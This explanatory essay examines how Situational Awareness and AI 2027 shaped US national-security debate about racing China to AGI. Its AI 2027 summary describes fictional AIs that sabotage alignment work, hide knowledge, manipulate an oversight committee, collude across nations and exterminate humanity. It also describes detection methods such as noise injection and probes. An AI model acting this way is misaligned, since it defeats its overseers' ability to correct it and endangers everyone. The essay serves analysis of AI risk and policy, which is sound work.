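# How Situational Awareness and AI 2027 were read as arguments for racing China to AGI

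## The two texts, their readers and the debate they entered

*Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* are forecasts of how artificial intelligence might develop in the second half of the 2020s. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former employee of the AI company OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. The AI Futures Project, a small American nonprofit, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. Both texts describe the United States and China competing to build AI more capable than any human, and both contain warnings that the competition could end in catastrophe. Some people who work on American national security took the forecasts as reasons to build advanced AI faster than China, while others took them as reasons to slow the work down or guard it better. Still others did not accept that such AI was near. Their disagreement raises the more general question of how far a scenario's framing decides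 the policy that readers take from it.

### Two forecasts with different aims

Aschenbrenner started at Columbia University at fifteen and graduated at nineteen. At OpenAI he joined the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. By his account, as reported in The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document, and the company considered this a leak. He published *Situational Awareness* on June 4. It has five chapters and runs to 50,000 words over 165 pages, according to *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (Axios, 2024).

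*Situational Awareness* is a book-length series of essays. Aschenbrenner wrote each one to stand on its own, though he urges people to read them all. Someone who reads the chapter on China but not the one on controlling AI can come away with a different idea of what he wants than someone who does the reverse.

*Situational Awareness* is both a forecast and a political programme. Leopold Aschenbrenner presents its story as the single most likely course of the decade, though he expects to have got important parts of it wrong. In the last chapter, *Parting Thoughts*, he disagrees both with people who call for an indefinite pause in AI development and with enthusiasts who deny that it carries serious risks. He calls his own position "AGI realism" and gives it three tenets: superintelligence is a matter of national security, America must lead, and "we need to not screw it up".

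Aschenbrenner, who wrote *Situational Awareness*, also had money at stake. He launched an investment fund alongside the essays, and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history of the race idea, reports that the fund now manages over $1.5 billion, mostly in energy companies, chips and data centres. An investor in those industries gains if governments believe that a vast build-out is coming. But Aschenbrenner mentions betting heavily on the chipmaker Nvidia in early 2023, more than a year before he published, which suggests that he already believed in the build-out before he started the fund.

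*AI 2027* is shorter, at 71 pages, and is written as a story. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI until 2024, led the project. He wrote the content with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it in livelier prose. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, largely month by month. In late 2027, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that its AI has goals of its own, and the story splits into a race ending and a slowdown ending depending on how the company responds. Forecasts of computing power, timing and AI goals accompany the story. Before publishing, the AI Futures Project collected comments from over 100 people and ran about 25 tabletop exercises, structured games in which people play governments and companies in a hypothetical crisis.

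*AI 2027* states a narrower purpose than Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. It says that it is "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that its goal is predictive accuracy. The slowdown ending is not meant as a roadmap, although its authors think slowing down is the better choice at the point where the story divides. They planned to make policy recommendations in later work.

Accuracy was not the only aim of *AI 2027*. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that the team also chose the scenario form because it reaches a wide audience and makes the subject feel more pressing than an abstract argument does. The AI Futures Project says on its website that it hopes to help policymakers and others act and steer towards a better outcome. Forecasting as accurately as possible is compatible with wanting people to act, but it leaves readers to work out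 what the action should be. Readers who take *Situational Awareness* as a call to outpace China can point to a tenet that Aschenbrenner wrote down, while those who take *AI 2027* that way have to infer the call from the plot.

Many people took the year in *AI 2027*'s title as its forecast. In *Introducing AI 2027*, the Astral Codex Ten post that launched the scenario, Alexander told readers to think of it as an "80th percentile fast scenario". Kokotajlo still considered 2027 the most likely single year for the intelligence explosion, but his median had already moved to 2028. Lifland told AXRP that the title drew more attention to timing than the team had anticipated, and that some readers were annoyed to learn that 2027 was not the team's median. He also said that Kokotajlo's median for AGI later moved to about 2030, with roughly a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2027.

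### The vocabulary

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled humans. Lifland described a stricter standard to AXRP, under which AI must be better than the top human experts at practically every cognitive task. Because usage varies, two officials who both expect AGI by 2030 may expect AI with quite different abilities.

Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Lifland's team roughly defines "far better" as a lead over the best human that is twice the best human's lead over the median human.

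In both texts, AGI leads to superintelligence through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI and progress accelerates rapidly as each improvement speeds up further research. *AI 2027* expresses this effect as a multiplier on the pace of algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in training methods rather than additional computing power. With a multiplier of 1.5, a company achieves in one week what would otherwise take a week and a half. In the story, the multiplier rises from 1.5 in early 2026 to about 50 by September 2027. Aschenbrenner supposes that hundreds of millions of AGIs could compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less.

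Misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers did not intend. The problem arises because developers train a system towards good behaviour but cannot write its goals in directly or reliably check which goals it has acquired. Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct or stop AI systems. Misalignment can exist without loss of control. For example, one fictional system in *AI 2027* flatters its users and hides its failures, but it does not plot against anyone and its developers could still switch it off.

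A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. A few months' lead in a technology does not ordinarily confer one, but during an intelligence explosion a few months might separate roughly human-level AI from something much stronger. *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner's chapter on China, treats such a lead as possibly decisive, which makes a forecast about software research a matter for defence ministries. The speed of progress makes a rival's lead frightening, but it also leaves less time to find out whether one's own system is under control.

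### What Washington already believed about China

The national security audience for the two texts consists of officials, legislators and their advisers, defence and intelligence staff, and analysts at think tanks. Nearly all of them probably already had an opinion on China when they came to the subject.

Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American defence and technology circles reacted at once. In a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*, the contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS compared the moment to the space race. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting American innovation would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2019 the Secretary of Defense, Mark Esper, cited China's ambitions when he asked technology companies to work with the military.

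In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, reported that the United States was not sufficiently prepared. The commissioners wrote that China's "plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". They recommended more federal research money, a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter export controls on chip-making equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed broad controls on selling advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later.

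Much of this had little to do with AGI. Transformer summarises the commission's concerns as money, military adoption and supply chains, all of which could worry someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy. But the idea of a race to AGI was also circulating. As early as 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. After ChatGPT's release, three ideas spread together among policy people: that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would gain lasting dominance. By the time Aschenbrenner's essays appeared, some officials already held the beliefs on which his argument depends.

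The Transformer article needs some care as evidence. Its author argues that technology companies promoted the race idea for their own benefit, and she chooses examples that support this. She also discloses that Transformer's main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, funded two of the research institutions she credits with shaping Biden's policy. Still, the 2017 plan, the 2021 report and the 2022 controls are on the public record, and they are enough to establish the order of events.

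That order limits what anyone can infer from a reader's enthusiasm for racing. An official who finished *Situational Awareness* in June 2024 convinced that America must beat China may well have believed it already. The text could still have influenced him, for instance by adding a deadline and a mechanism to an old rivalry. The year 2027 was already significant in defence circles, where many people believe that Xi Jinping has told his forces to be ready to invade Taiwan by then. Showing that a text led someone to read it as a case for racing requires knowing what that person thought beforehand, and this is unknown for most officials.

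### Four ways to read them

Readers who adopt the race reading treat a scenario as a reason for the United States to build advanced AI faster than China. They tend to favour more power stations and data centres, and often fewer rules for the companies involved.

A second group of readers finds a warning about loss of control. They are most concerned that developers may not be able to correct what they build, so they think the sensible responses are to slow down, test more, or agree on limits with other countries, including China.

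Other readers focus on theft. In both texts Chinese spies can get at the secrets of American laboratories, and in *AI 2027* they steal a model's weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained AI system. These readers want background checks, counter-intelligence and hardened data centres. Their warning about security is broadly similar to the warning about loss of control, since both are reasons for care, but the two have different implications for racing. Stolen weights are a disaster chiefly for a country that means to stay ahead, so a supporter of the race can adopt the whole security programme without giving anything up. A machine that nobody can correct, by contrast, would be dangerous even if China had no AI industry.

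Finally, a reader can reject the premises. In *AI Timelines and National Security*, a review for the national security site Lawfare, Kannegieter (2024) objected that Aschenbrenner's case for imminent AGI rested on assumptions that needed further scrutiny. A reader can also doubt that a short lead would be decisive, or that China is racing towards AGI at all. Someone who rejects the premises can still respect the text. Inference Magazine's *Review: AI 2027* distinguished reading the scenario as a forecast from reading it as speculative fiction that tries to win converts, and recommended reading it both ways.

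One person can hold several of these readings, as Aschenbrenner clearly does. He wants America to win, the laboratories locked down, and a lead long enough to use some of it for safety work. The same combination appears in military writing on AGI. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article on the Marine Corps University website, calls for a philosophy of war with which the "Free World" would both win the AGI race and avert the existential risks that remain for the winner. Sorting readers into racers and worriers will therefore misplace many of them. A better test is what they would give up when these aims conflict, for example if the lead over China is two months and the safety team asks for six months.

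Very few officials have answered that question in public, or said much about the texts at all. One exception is Vice President JD Vance, who has said that he read *AI 2027*, as 80,000 Hours' *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means* notes. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page lists congressional staffers among the participants in its tabletop exercises but does not give their conclusions. Kokotajlo and Lifland discussed the scenario on Lawfare's podcast within two weeks of its publication (Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025, *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report*), so it reached national security lawyers early. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* reports almost a million visitors to the site in the first few weeks, but that figure does not separate government readers from the general public.

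The readers who commented publicly are a poor sample of all readers. Reviewers tend to write when they have an objection. Officials speak in support of policies their governments have already chosen, and a staffer who changed his mind after a private briefing would have had little reason to announce it. Lifland told AXRP that the response to AI 2027 was mostly positive, including from people who thought the scenario was wrong but worth reading. He co-wrote it, and people who admire a work are probably more inclined to tell its authors what they think.

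## What Situational Awareness argues about China

Aschenbrenner's argument about China starts from his forecast of rapid AI progress. He expects AI to improve so fast that a lead of a year or two will decide which country dominates the others, and most of his recommendations follow from this expectation. If AI improved at an ordinary pace, a country a year behind could cope, as countries do when they are behind in stealth aircraft or hypersonic missiles.

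### From AGI to superintelligence

The New Atlantis quotes Aschenbrenner as calling AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", a date he reaches by extending trends. In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he estimates that algorithms improve by about half an order of magnitude a year, so the same result takes roughly a third of the computing power a year later. Companies were adding computing power at about the same rate. He estimated that these gains had taken OpenAI's models from the level of a preschooler (GPT-2) to that of a smart high-school student (GPT-4). He thought the same trends could bring AI to the level of the best human AI researchers by the end of 2027.

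At this stage, Aschenbrenner needs machines to take over only AI research. This work requires no robots or wet labs, since researchers read papers, think of experiments, run them on computers and interpret the results. He expects tens of millions of advanced chips to be available by 2027, enough to generate about a trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) an hour. He assumes that a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, so the chips could do the thinking of about 200 million people. Developers who kept half the chips for experiments would still have the equivalent of 100 million researchers, compared with a few hundred at a leading company in 2024.

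*Situational Awareness* claims that artificial researchers would make research ten times faster, not a million times, because they would have to share a limited supply of computing power for their experiments. It describes this limit as the most important bottleneck.

Aschenbrenner also answers the objection that ideas get harder to find as a field matures. Improvement of half an order of magnitude a year adds up to a hundredfold in four years, and he guesses that the research effort at a leading company grew about tenfold over the same period. If ten times the effort is enough for a hundredfold improvement, and that improvement lets the company run a hundred times as many artificial researchers, progress can sustain itself. He calls this "napkin math", and it depends heavily on his guess about research effort. He allows for some delay, expecting superintelligence within a year, or at most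 a few years, of fully automated AI research.

### Why he thinks a lead would be decisive

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner compares the military advantage of superintelligence to the American-led coalition's technological advantage in the Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The coalition, with technology 20 to 30 years ahead, won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, compared with 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi dead. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could produce an equal mismatch, because a billion artificial scientists could get through decades of weapons research in that time. In his view, even nuclear weapons would not protect the weaker side. Better sensors could find its submarines, tiny drones could sabotage its missiles on the ground, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors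 for every missile it launched.

The Gulf War supports only part of this. The coalition's weapons were already in service, whereas a country with a new superintelligence would still have to design, test and build its own. Aschenbrenner grants that unknown frictions could slow that work. To explain how a lead of only months could be decisive, he relies on weapons that require less industry, such as hacking that shuts down an enemy's forces, small drone swarms aimed at its leaders, and engineered diseases. Someone could accept that a three-year lead would be decisive but doubt that a three-month lead would be, and would then have much less reason to hurry.

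Aschenbrenner says that he does not know what the Chinese Communist Party intends. He fears the party partly because of its record, including the detention of a million Uyghurs and the suppression of Hong Kong. He also fears that a Chinese victory might be permanent. Past dictators had to worry about coups and uprisings, but a dictator with superintelligence, whose soldiers and police were obedient machines, would not.

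### How China could catch up

Aschenbrenner did not think China was close behind in 2024. He rated its language models as at best comparable to those of second-tier American companies, and thought the Chinese Communist Party had probably not yet grasped what AGI would mean. But he writes in *The Free World Must Prevail* that once it does, China can "outbuild the US and steal the algorithms".

Chinese factories could already make chips of the same generation as Nvidia's A100, though Aschenbrenner noted that nobody knew how many. He estimated that Huawei's version cost two to three times as much as Nvidia's for the same performance. He thought China could bear the extra cost, because making the chips is only a small part of the cost of a data centre. He expected electricity to be the tighter limit, and China had added roughly as much generating capacity over the previous decade as the whole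 United States has.

American companies had better algorithms, and Aschenbrenner expected that advantage to be worth 10 or even 100 times more computing power within a few years if they kept it secret. But someone could explain the essentials in an hour-long call. In *Lock Down the Labs*, his chapter on security, he wrote that the scenario that worried him most was the theft of an automated AI researcher's weights just before the intelligence explosion. China could then start its own, and might get through it faster by taking fewer precautions.

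Aschenbrenner thinks Americans should plan for a full Chinese AGI effort, but he does not report that one is under way. He also expects dramatic advances in AI to alert the Chinese Communist Party just as they alert Washington. If he is right, a faster American programme could bring forward the Chinese effort it was meant to outrun. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a critique posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and calls his whole narrative "performative", meaning that it makes the dangerous world he describes more likely.

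### What the lead is for

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to lead so that China cannot dominate it and so that developers have time to make superintelligence safe. He explains the second reason by comparing a two-year lead with a two-month lead.

Developers who see warning signs in the middle of an intelligence explosion might want to pause for six months, the length of delay Aschenbrenner uses as an example, to investigate before they train the next system. If China kept going, the pause would cut a 24-month lead to 18 months, but it would turn a two-month lead into a four-month deficit at a time when he thinks months could be decisive. With so short a lead, he predicts in *The Free World Must Prevail*, the United States would "almost certainly race, no holds barred". A two-year lead would let it "cash in" part of its advantage for more time. He would use the time to do alignment research,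 develop defences against newly invented weapons, and let officials make decisions at a human pace.

This reasoning supports going faster and slowing down equally. A longer lead makes it easier to pause later without being overtaken, but it reduces the risk from misaligned AI only if the leading country uses some of it to slow down and work on safety. A country that starts two years ahead and then goes at full speed runs the same technical risks as one that goes at full speed with a two-month lead.

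The military premise also makes the safety plan harder to carry out. A government that believes a few months could decide the balance of power will be reluctant to give up any of them, however long its lead. It would also have to rely on intelligence reports about a secret Chinese programme to know how long its lead was.

It is also unclear whether a two-year lead is available. A commenter in the forum thread *How did Leopold do?* puts two families of openly released Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 and Qwen, about three to six months behind the best models. This is weak evidence, and companies in either country may have better models that they haven't released. Still, a gap of three to six months is much closer to the lead Aschenbrenner fears than to the two-year lead he wants.

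### Competition and caution in the same chapters

A country can keep its lead by building faster or by stopping its rival from stealing its work. Aschenbrenner considers the second more important in the short run, and in *Lock Down the Labs* he calls better security "maybe even the single most important thing" to do now. He wants data centres to be cut off from outside networks and physically protected like military bases. Researchers would work in secure rooms, be vetted and constantly monitored, and have less freedom to leave their jobs.

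Aschenbrenner accepts that tighter security would slow American companies down. If it slowed research by 10%, he argues, the country would still keep 90% of an advantage that spies would otherwise reduce to nothing. A company that adopted the measures alone would fall behind its competitors, so he wants all of them to do so. He also predicted in June 2024 that American companies would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period has ended, but outsiders can hardly check the prediction because successful spying stays secret.

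He warns just as directly about alignment. In *IIIc. Superalignment* he explains that developers steer current models by having people rate their answers and reinforcing the good ones. This method fails once people cannot judge the answers. If a system wrote a million lines of code in a programming language it had invented, a human rater could not tell whether the code contained a backdoor. A system that learned to make money by trial and error might also learn to lie or commit fraud, because these can work.

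Aschenbrenner believes that researchers can solve the alignment problem. He says he is "not a doomer" and that misaligned superintelligence is probably not the biggest danger. He worries more about new weapons of mass destruction and destructive wars. But he also writes that "we're counting way too much on luck", and he asks developers to take precautions that would slow them down. He wants them to be willing to devote a large fraction of their computing power to alignment research, put off the riskier training methods for as long as possible, and treat the approval of each new generation of superintelligence as seriously as a decision to launch a military operation. In the same chapter, he expects armed forces to adopt these systems within a few years, because holding back would let adversaries dominate.

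In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner writes that "the United States must win", but also that barely winning a close race would probably be a pyrrhic victory. Each country would have a strong incentive to attack the other's data centres before its rival became unbeatable. He sees a real chance that the last stage of the race will coincide with a world war, possibly over Taiwan.

### The government project

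Aschenbrenner concludes that private companies cannot manage all this. In *IV. The Project* he predicts that the American government will take charge of AGI development in some form by 2027 or 2028, though he does not expect outright nationalisation. The leading companies might merge more or less voluntarily, or form a joint venture with the government and the cloud computing firms, with a relationship to the government like that of Boeing and Lockheed Martin to the Pentagon. Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and electricity, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Britain, Japan, South Korea and the NATO countries would join a coalition around the project.

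Aschenbrenner says that his main claim is descriptive and that a government AGI project will come whether anyone likes it or not. But he also calls the project the only sane option and thinks it would be better to start early than late, so readers can reasonably treat the chapter as a recommendation.

Several of Aschenbrenner's reasons for wanting a government project concern American companies as much as China. He does not want a chief executive to command something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal. He doubts that companies could withstand a determined Chinese espionage campaign without help from American intelligence agencies. He also thinks commercial competition could push all of them to rush through the intelligence explosion. If one American company paused for six months, another might overtake it, and the national lead over China would not have improved safety, whereas a single project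 could decide to wait. He is not confident that a government would handle this competently, but he trusts start-ups less.

### The offer to China

Aschenbrenner calls the hope for an early safety treaty "fanciful". If governments took superintelligence seriously enough to fear it, they would also see that a lag of months could become permanent, so each would have reason to cheat and to suspect the other of cheating.

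In a footnote to *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner compares an agreement to hold back superintelligence with nuclear arms control. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union cut their arsenals but kept thousands of weapons each. If one had secretly built more, the other could still have retaliated, so the agreement was stable. If no country had nuclear weapons, one that secretly built a few could threaten all the others. Aschenbrenner thinks a superintelligence agreement would resemble a world without nuclear weapons, because a short secret programme could give the cheater an overwhelming advantage. His objection applies mainly to the period just before and after superintelligence arrives. It also depends on the premise that a lead of months is decisive, so anyone who doubts this has less reason to rule out a treaty.

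*Situational Awareness* argues that the United States should offer China and other adversaries a deal once it is clear that America will win. The United States would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, they would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. *IV. The Project* describes a similar offer to a wider group of countries, modelled on the bargain in which states gave up nuclear weapons and received help with civilian nuclear power. Those countries would give up their own superintelligence projects, and the United States would commit not to use superintelligence against them offensively.

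Aschenbrenner expects China to accept the US offer because it would have no hope of winning. However, China would have to trust a promise that the United States could soon break without fear of retaliation, and the offer would come when, by his own account, the temptation to strike first is greatest. He recognises this danger and gives preventing a last-ditch attack as one reason for making the offer.

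### How far the race reading is a misreading

Readers are right that Aschenbrenner wants the United States to stay ahead of China. In *V. Parting Thoughts* he says that American leadership rules out a simple pause and requires rapidly expanding electricity generation for AI data centres. Citing *Situational Awareness* in support of a moratorium, or of a treaty with Beijing before the United States has won, contradicts its argument.

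Readers misread *Situational Awareness* when they take up its call for speed but leave out what the speed is meant to achieve. Aschenbrenner's idea of American leadership itself includes much stricter security and keeping the core infrastructure out of Middle Eastern dictatorships, both of which restrict what companies may do. By his argument, if the United States built data centres quickly while companies guarded their secrets like ordinary start-ups, it would be building AGI for China. Winning a two-year lead without using any of it for safety would defeat one of his two reasons for wanting the lead. Even a short reader's digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Summary of Situational Awareness*, lists stolen weights and the difficulty of alignment alongside the danger of China reaching AGI first.

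Aschenbrenner nevertheless made the precautions in his plan easy to drop. Construction can start at once, but the pause for safety would come only in a future emergency, and the people in charge may never think it necessary. He asks for very high confidence in alignment before each large step, but he gives no measurement that would show when developers have reached it, and he describes the science of measuring alignment as in its infancy. Security is the exception, since he wants it immediately and explains what it involves.

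*Situational Awareness* gives the least guidance on what to do once the lead has shrunk. In *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner imagines officials who have ambiguous signs of misalignment and are considering a three-month delay when they learn that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He doesn't say whether they should delay, and argues only that a proper chain of command would handle the decision better than a start-up would. Readers can therefore claim to be following *Situational Awareness* whether they think the officials should press on or stop.

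### Aschenbrenner since 2024

Aschenbrenner's public career since the essay has been mainly in finance. Buchwald (2026), in *Situational Awareness, the hedge fund making headlines, explained*, reports that his fund, also called Situational Awareness, had early backing from the founders of the payments company Stripe and grew from hundreds of millions of dollars to tens of billions in about two years. The fund bought shares with borrowed money, and when AI stocks fell in July 2026 it had to sell most of its public holdings to a larger fund, Citadel. The Straits Times' *Who is Leopold Aschenbrenner and why is Wall Street watching?* lists a stake in the AI developer Anthropic among its private investments. Stanciuc (2026), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value*, reports that the fund had placed a new bet of $400 million by 6 August. These articles cover his investments and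 don't indicate whether his views on China have changed.

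## What the two endings of AI 2027 show

Aschenbrenner did not say what officials should do if they found ambiguous signs of misalignment while China was close behind. *AI 2027* puts a fictional American committee in almost exactly that position and follows both choices it could make. One ends with everyone dead, and the other with the United States in charge of the world.

### How the American lead shrinks

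China starts the story behind the United States. In mid-2026 it has about 12% of the world's computing power for AI, made up of smuggled Taiwanese chips, older foreign chips, and domestic chips about three years behind the best. DeepCent trails OpenBrain by around six months. The General Secretary has always preferred factories to software companies, but hawks in his party tell him he can no longer ignore the race to AGI. He begins to nationalise Chinese AI research. The companies pool their knowledge under DeepCent's leadership, and over 80% of new chips go to a guarded site at the Tianwan nuclear power plant.

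In AI 2027, Chinese intelligence officers believe they can steal a model's weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. Instead of taking Agent-1, OpenBrain's current model, they wait for a better one. In February 2027 they steal Agent-2, which has tripled the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic research. Using an insider's credentials, the thieves copy about 4% of the model from each of some 25 servers, finishing in under two hours. The US President orders cyberattacks on DeepCent in retaliation, but they do little damage because the Chinese site has cut its outside connections. Both countries move forces around Taiwan.

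The stolen model does not make up for China's shortage of chips. By August the American lead over DeepCent has fallen from six months to two, and DeepCent's AI speeds up research tenfold, compared with 25-fold at OpenBrain. Each month of the lead now represents much more research, because OpenBrain's multiplier rose from 10 to 25 over the summer. Two months of its work equals roughly two to four years at the ordinary pace.

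The White House responds by trying to widen the gap. It tightens chip export controls and wiretaps OpenBrain's employees, which exposes the last Chinese spy. It also asks the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese data centres. American diplomats consider what an arms control treaty for AI might look like, but their superiors would rather increase the lead. China fears losing and approaches the Americans about a treaty, but fails to get one.

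### The evidence against Agent-4

In September OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each better at AI research than any human. Agent-4's trainers mostly rewarded it for succeeding at difficult tasks. They also rewarded honesty, but outside a few areas they could not tell an honest answer from one that only looked honest. Agent-4 has ended up wanting to continue its research and gain influence, and it regards human instructions as a constraint. It plans to design a successor that will be loyal to it.

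OpenBrain's researchers have only circumstantial evidence of this. When they add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some alignment tasks, as if the unaltered model had been sabotaging them. Probes of its internal activity also suggest that it thinks about deception and AI takeover when its work gives it no reason to, though such probes often raise false alarms. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and have the older Agent-3 help design a system that people can understand, even if it is less capable.

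A whistleblower gives the team's memo to the *New York Times* in October. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and China, India, Israel and Russia join them. The White House sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company executives to supervise OpenBrain. Those who want to continue tell the committee that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is two months behind. They argue that a slowdown would give up the lead unless the United States sabotaged the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiated a last-minute treaty, and they consider both unlikely. The AI Futures Project adds in its summary of the story that the people making the decision would lose a lot of power by slowing down.

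The US government partly created the committee's dilemma. China asked about a treaty in August and publicly supported a pause in October, so the Americans had at least some reason to find out whether China would stop if they did.

### The race ending

In the race ending, the committee votes six to four to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the misalignment. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 is also extremely good at office politics. It works out what evidence would make the committee stop and ensures that they never see any.

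By November DeepCent is three months behind OpenBrain. Chinese safety researchers have frightened the General Secretary by arguing that AI may be misaligned, and he also fears that American AI could bring down his government. He offers large concessions in return for a treaty to pause AI development. Most Americans want to negotiate, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he agrees.

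The rivalry then helps the AIs take control. In 2028 Agent-5 persuades American commanders that China is building terrifying weapons, while the Chinese AIs make the same argument about America in Beijing. Both militaries give their AIs more authority, and both countries let them run new zones full of robot factories. In 2029 the two governments make peace and agree to replace their AIs with a jointly designed one, Consensus-1, which is supposed to care about both nations. But the American and Chinese AIs have secretly agreed to build Consensus-1 around their own goals. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons because humans are in the way of its expansion, then hunts down the survivors with drones. The AI Futures Project suggests that people's last plausible chance to keep control came in December 2027, a month after the President turned down the Chinese offer.

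### The slowdown ending

The slowdown ending begins with a six-to-four vote to slow down, the same margin as the vote against it in the race ending. OpenBrain locks the shared memory through which the copies of Agent-4 communicated, so they have to write to one another in English. It also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, who question isolated copies about the same work and catch them telling contradictory lies. Agent-4 turns out to have learned a great deal about how to read an AI's inner workings, and to have hidden this knowledge so that it could shape its successor. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down.

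The replacement, Safer-1, has to reason in English that people can follow. It is misaligned too, but its overseers can see any plotting. But Safer-1 makes research only 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4, and by December the United States has lost its lead.

To rebuild the American lead, the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government powers over private industry, to close the AGI projects of the next five American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power rises from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's share. This alarms China, which wants both countries to slow down and considers going to war if the Americans refuse. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint research project and an international inspection agency. Engineers in both countries have been working on ways to verify an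 agreement, but neither government wants to appear to give in, and the talks end without a deal.

By January 2028 OpenBrain has an aligned model, Safer-2. Its researchers developed it by trying many training methods and reading each model's thoughts to see what had gone wrong. DeepCent suspects its AI has the same fault as Agent-4, but it cannot slow down without falling further behind. The Chinese government orders it to use an alignment method that is quick and does not reduce performance, and hopes it works.

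In February the next model, Safer-3, gives the President three options. He can hold back and let China overtake him, race as hard as possible, or make a deal that lowers the risk of war and allows more time for caution. He chooses to race, under the slogan "We win, they lose". In April some people beg for more time to check Safer-4, the first superintelligence, but OpenBrain goes ahead because DeepCent is close behind. The slowdown in the ending's title therefore lasts only a few months before a second race begins.

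OpenBrain wins that race because Safer-4 really is aligned and DeepCent-2 is not. In July 2028 DeepCent-2 secretly admits to Safer-4 that it does not care about China and offers to betray it. Their bargain, which they hide inside a peace treaty, gives Safer-4 most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 the rest. Safer-4 tells the White House everything, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the treaty. Around 2030 Chinese protesters demand democracy, and the government's own AIs sabotage its attempts to suppress them. Drones help bring about a bloodless coup, and elections follow.

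| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| **United States** | Keeps its lead over China but loses control of its AI and is destroyed | Loses its lead, regains it with seized computing power and dominates a world government |
| **China** | Fails to get a pause treaty, loses control of its AI and is destroyed | Fails to get a mutual slowdown, and its AI betrays it; the Communist Party falls |
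| **Humanity** | Almost everyone dies in mid-2030 | Survives and grows rich, while a small committee controls the strongest AI |

In both endings of AI 2027, China keeps racing and its AI is misaligned. But China looks for an agreement before the committee votes and again after the vote in each ending, and it keeps racing because it never gets one. The plot therefore does not support the conclusion that China would never stop.

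### What the story leaves out

Each government could slow down or race, which gives four combinations. *AI 2027* covers only two of them, and China is racing in both. China never slows down first, even though its leaders come to suspect that their AI is dangerous. The two countries also don't reach a deal before October 2027. An earlier deal would have come while the gap in military power was smaller and both countries still had people who understood their own systems. The story doesn't show whether Washington would have answered a Chinese pause with one of its own, or whether an early treaty would have held.

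AI 2027 has no ending in which the United States slows down, China does not, and China wins, and hawks will notice the omission. In the slowdown ending, America loses its lead and regains it only because it can gather five times as much computing power as DeepCent. The other American companies also have to cooperate, and the AI Futures Project says in a note that their leaders choose not to sue and accept token payments. If they had gone to court, or if China had owned more chips, America might have lost the race by slowing down for a few months.

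AI 2027 also has no branch in which the United States races and its AI turns out to be safe. A reader who thinks ordinary training will probably produce an obedient AI would consider this the most likely outcome. Such a reader can prefer to race without ignoring the race ending, because they disagree with the premise that Agent-4 is misaligned. The committee's vote cannot settle that disagreement.

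Some of these gaps exist because AI 2027 has a single dominant American company. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two American rivals only one month behind. OpenBrain then has to worry about a domestic competitor before it worries about DeepCent, and an agreement with China alone would not remove the pressure on it.

### What the authors say they were doing

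*AI 2027* carries a disclaimer that it is "not a recommendation or exhortation". In a footnote to it, Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that people sometimes mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of creating a self-fulfilling prophecy. That would happen here if officials read that a race with China is inevitable and began to prepare for one, an effect that a critic of Aschenbrenner called "performative". Kokotajlo and Lifland "emphatically" deny wanting anything like this and write, "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass!"

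There is no good reason to doubt them, since their forecast ends in extinction. But the footnote is about their intentions, and a forecast can encourage a race that its authors don't want.

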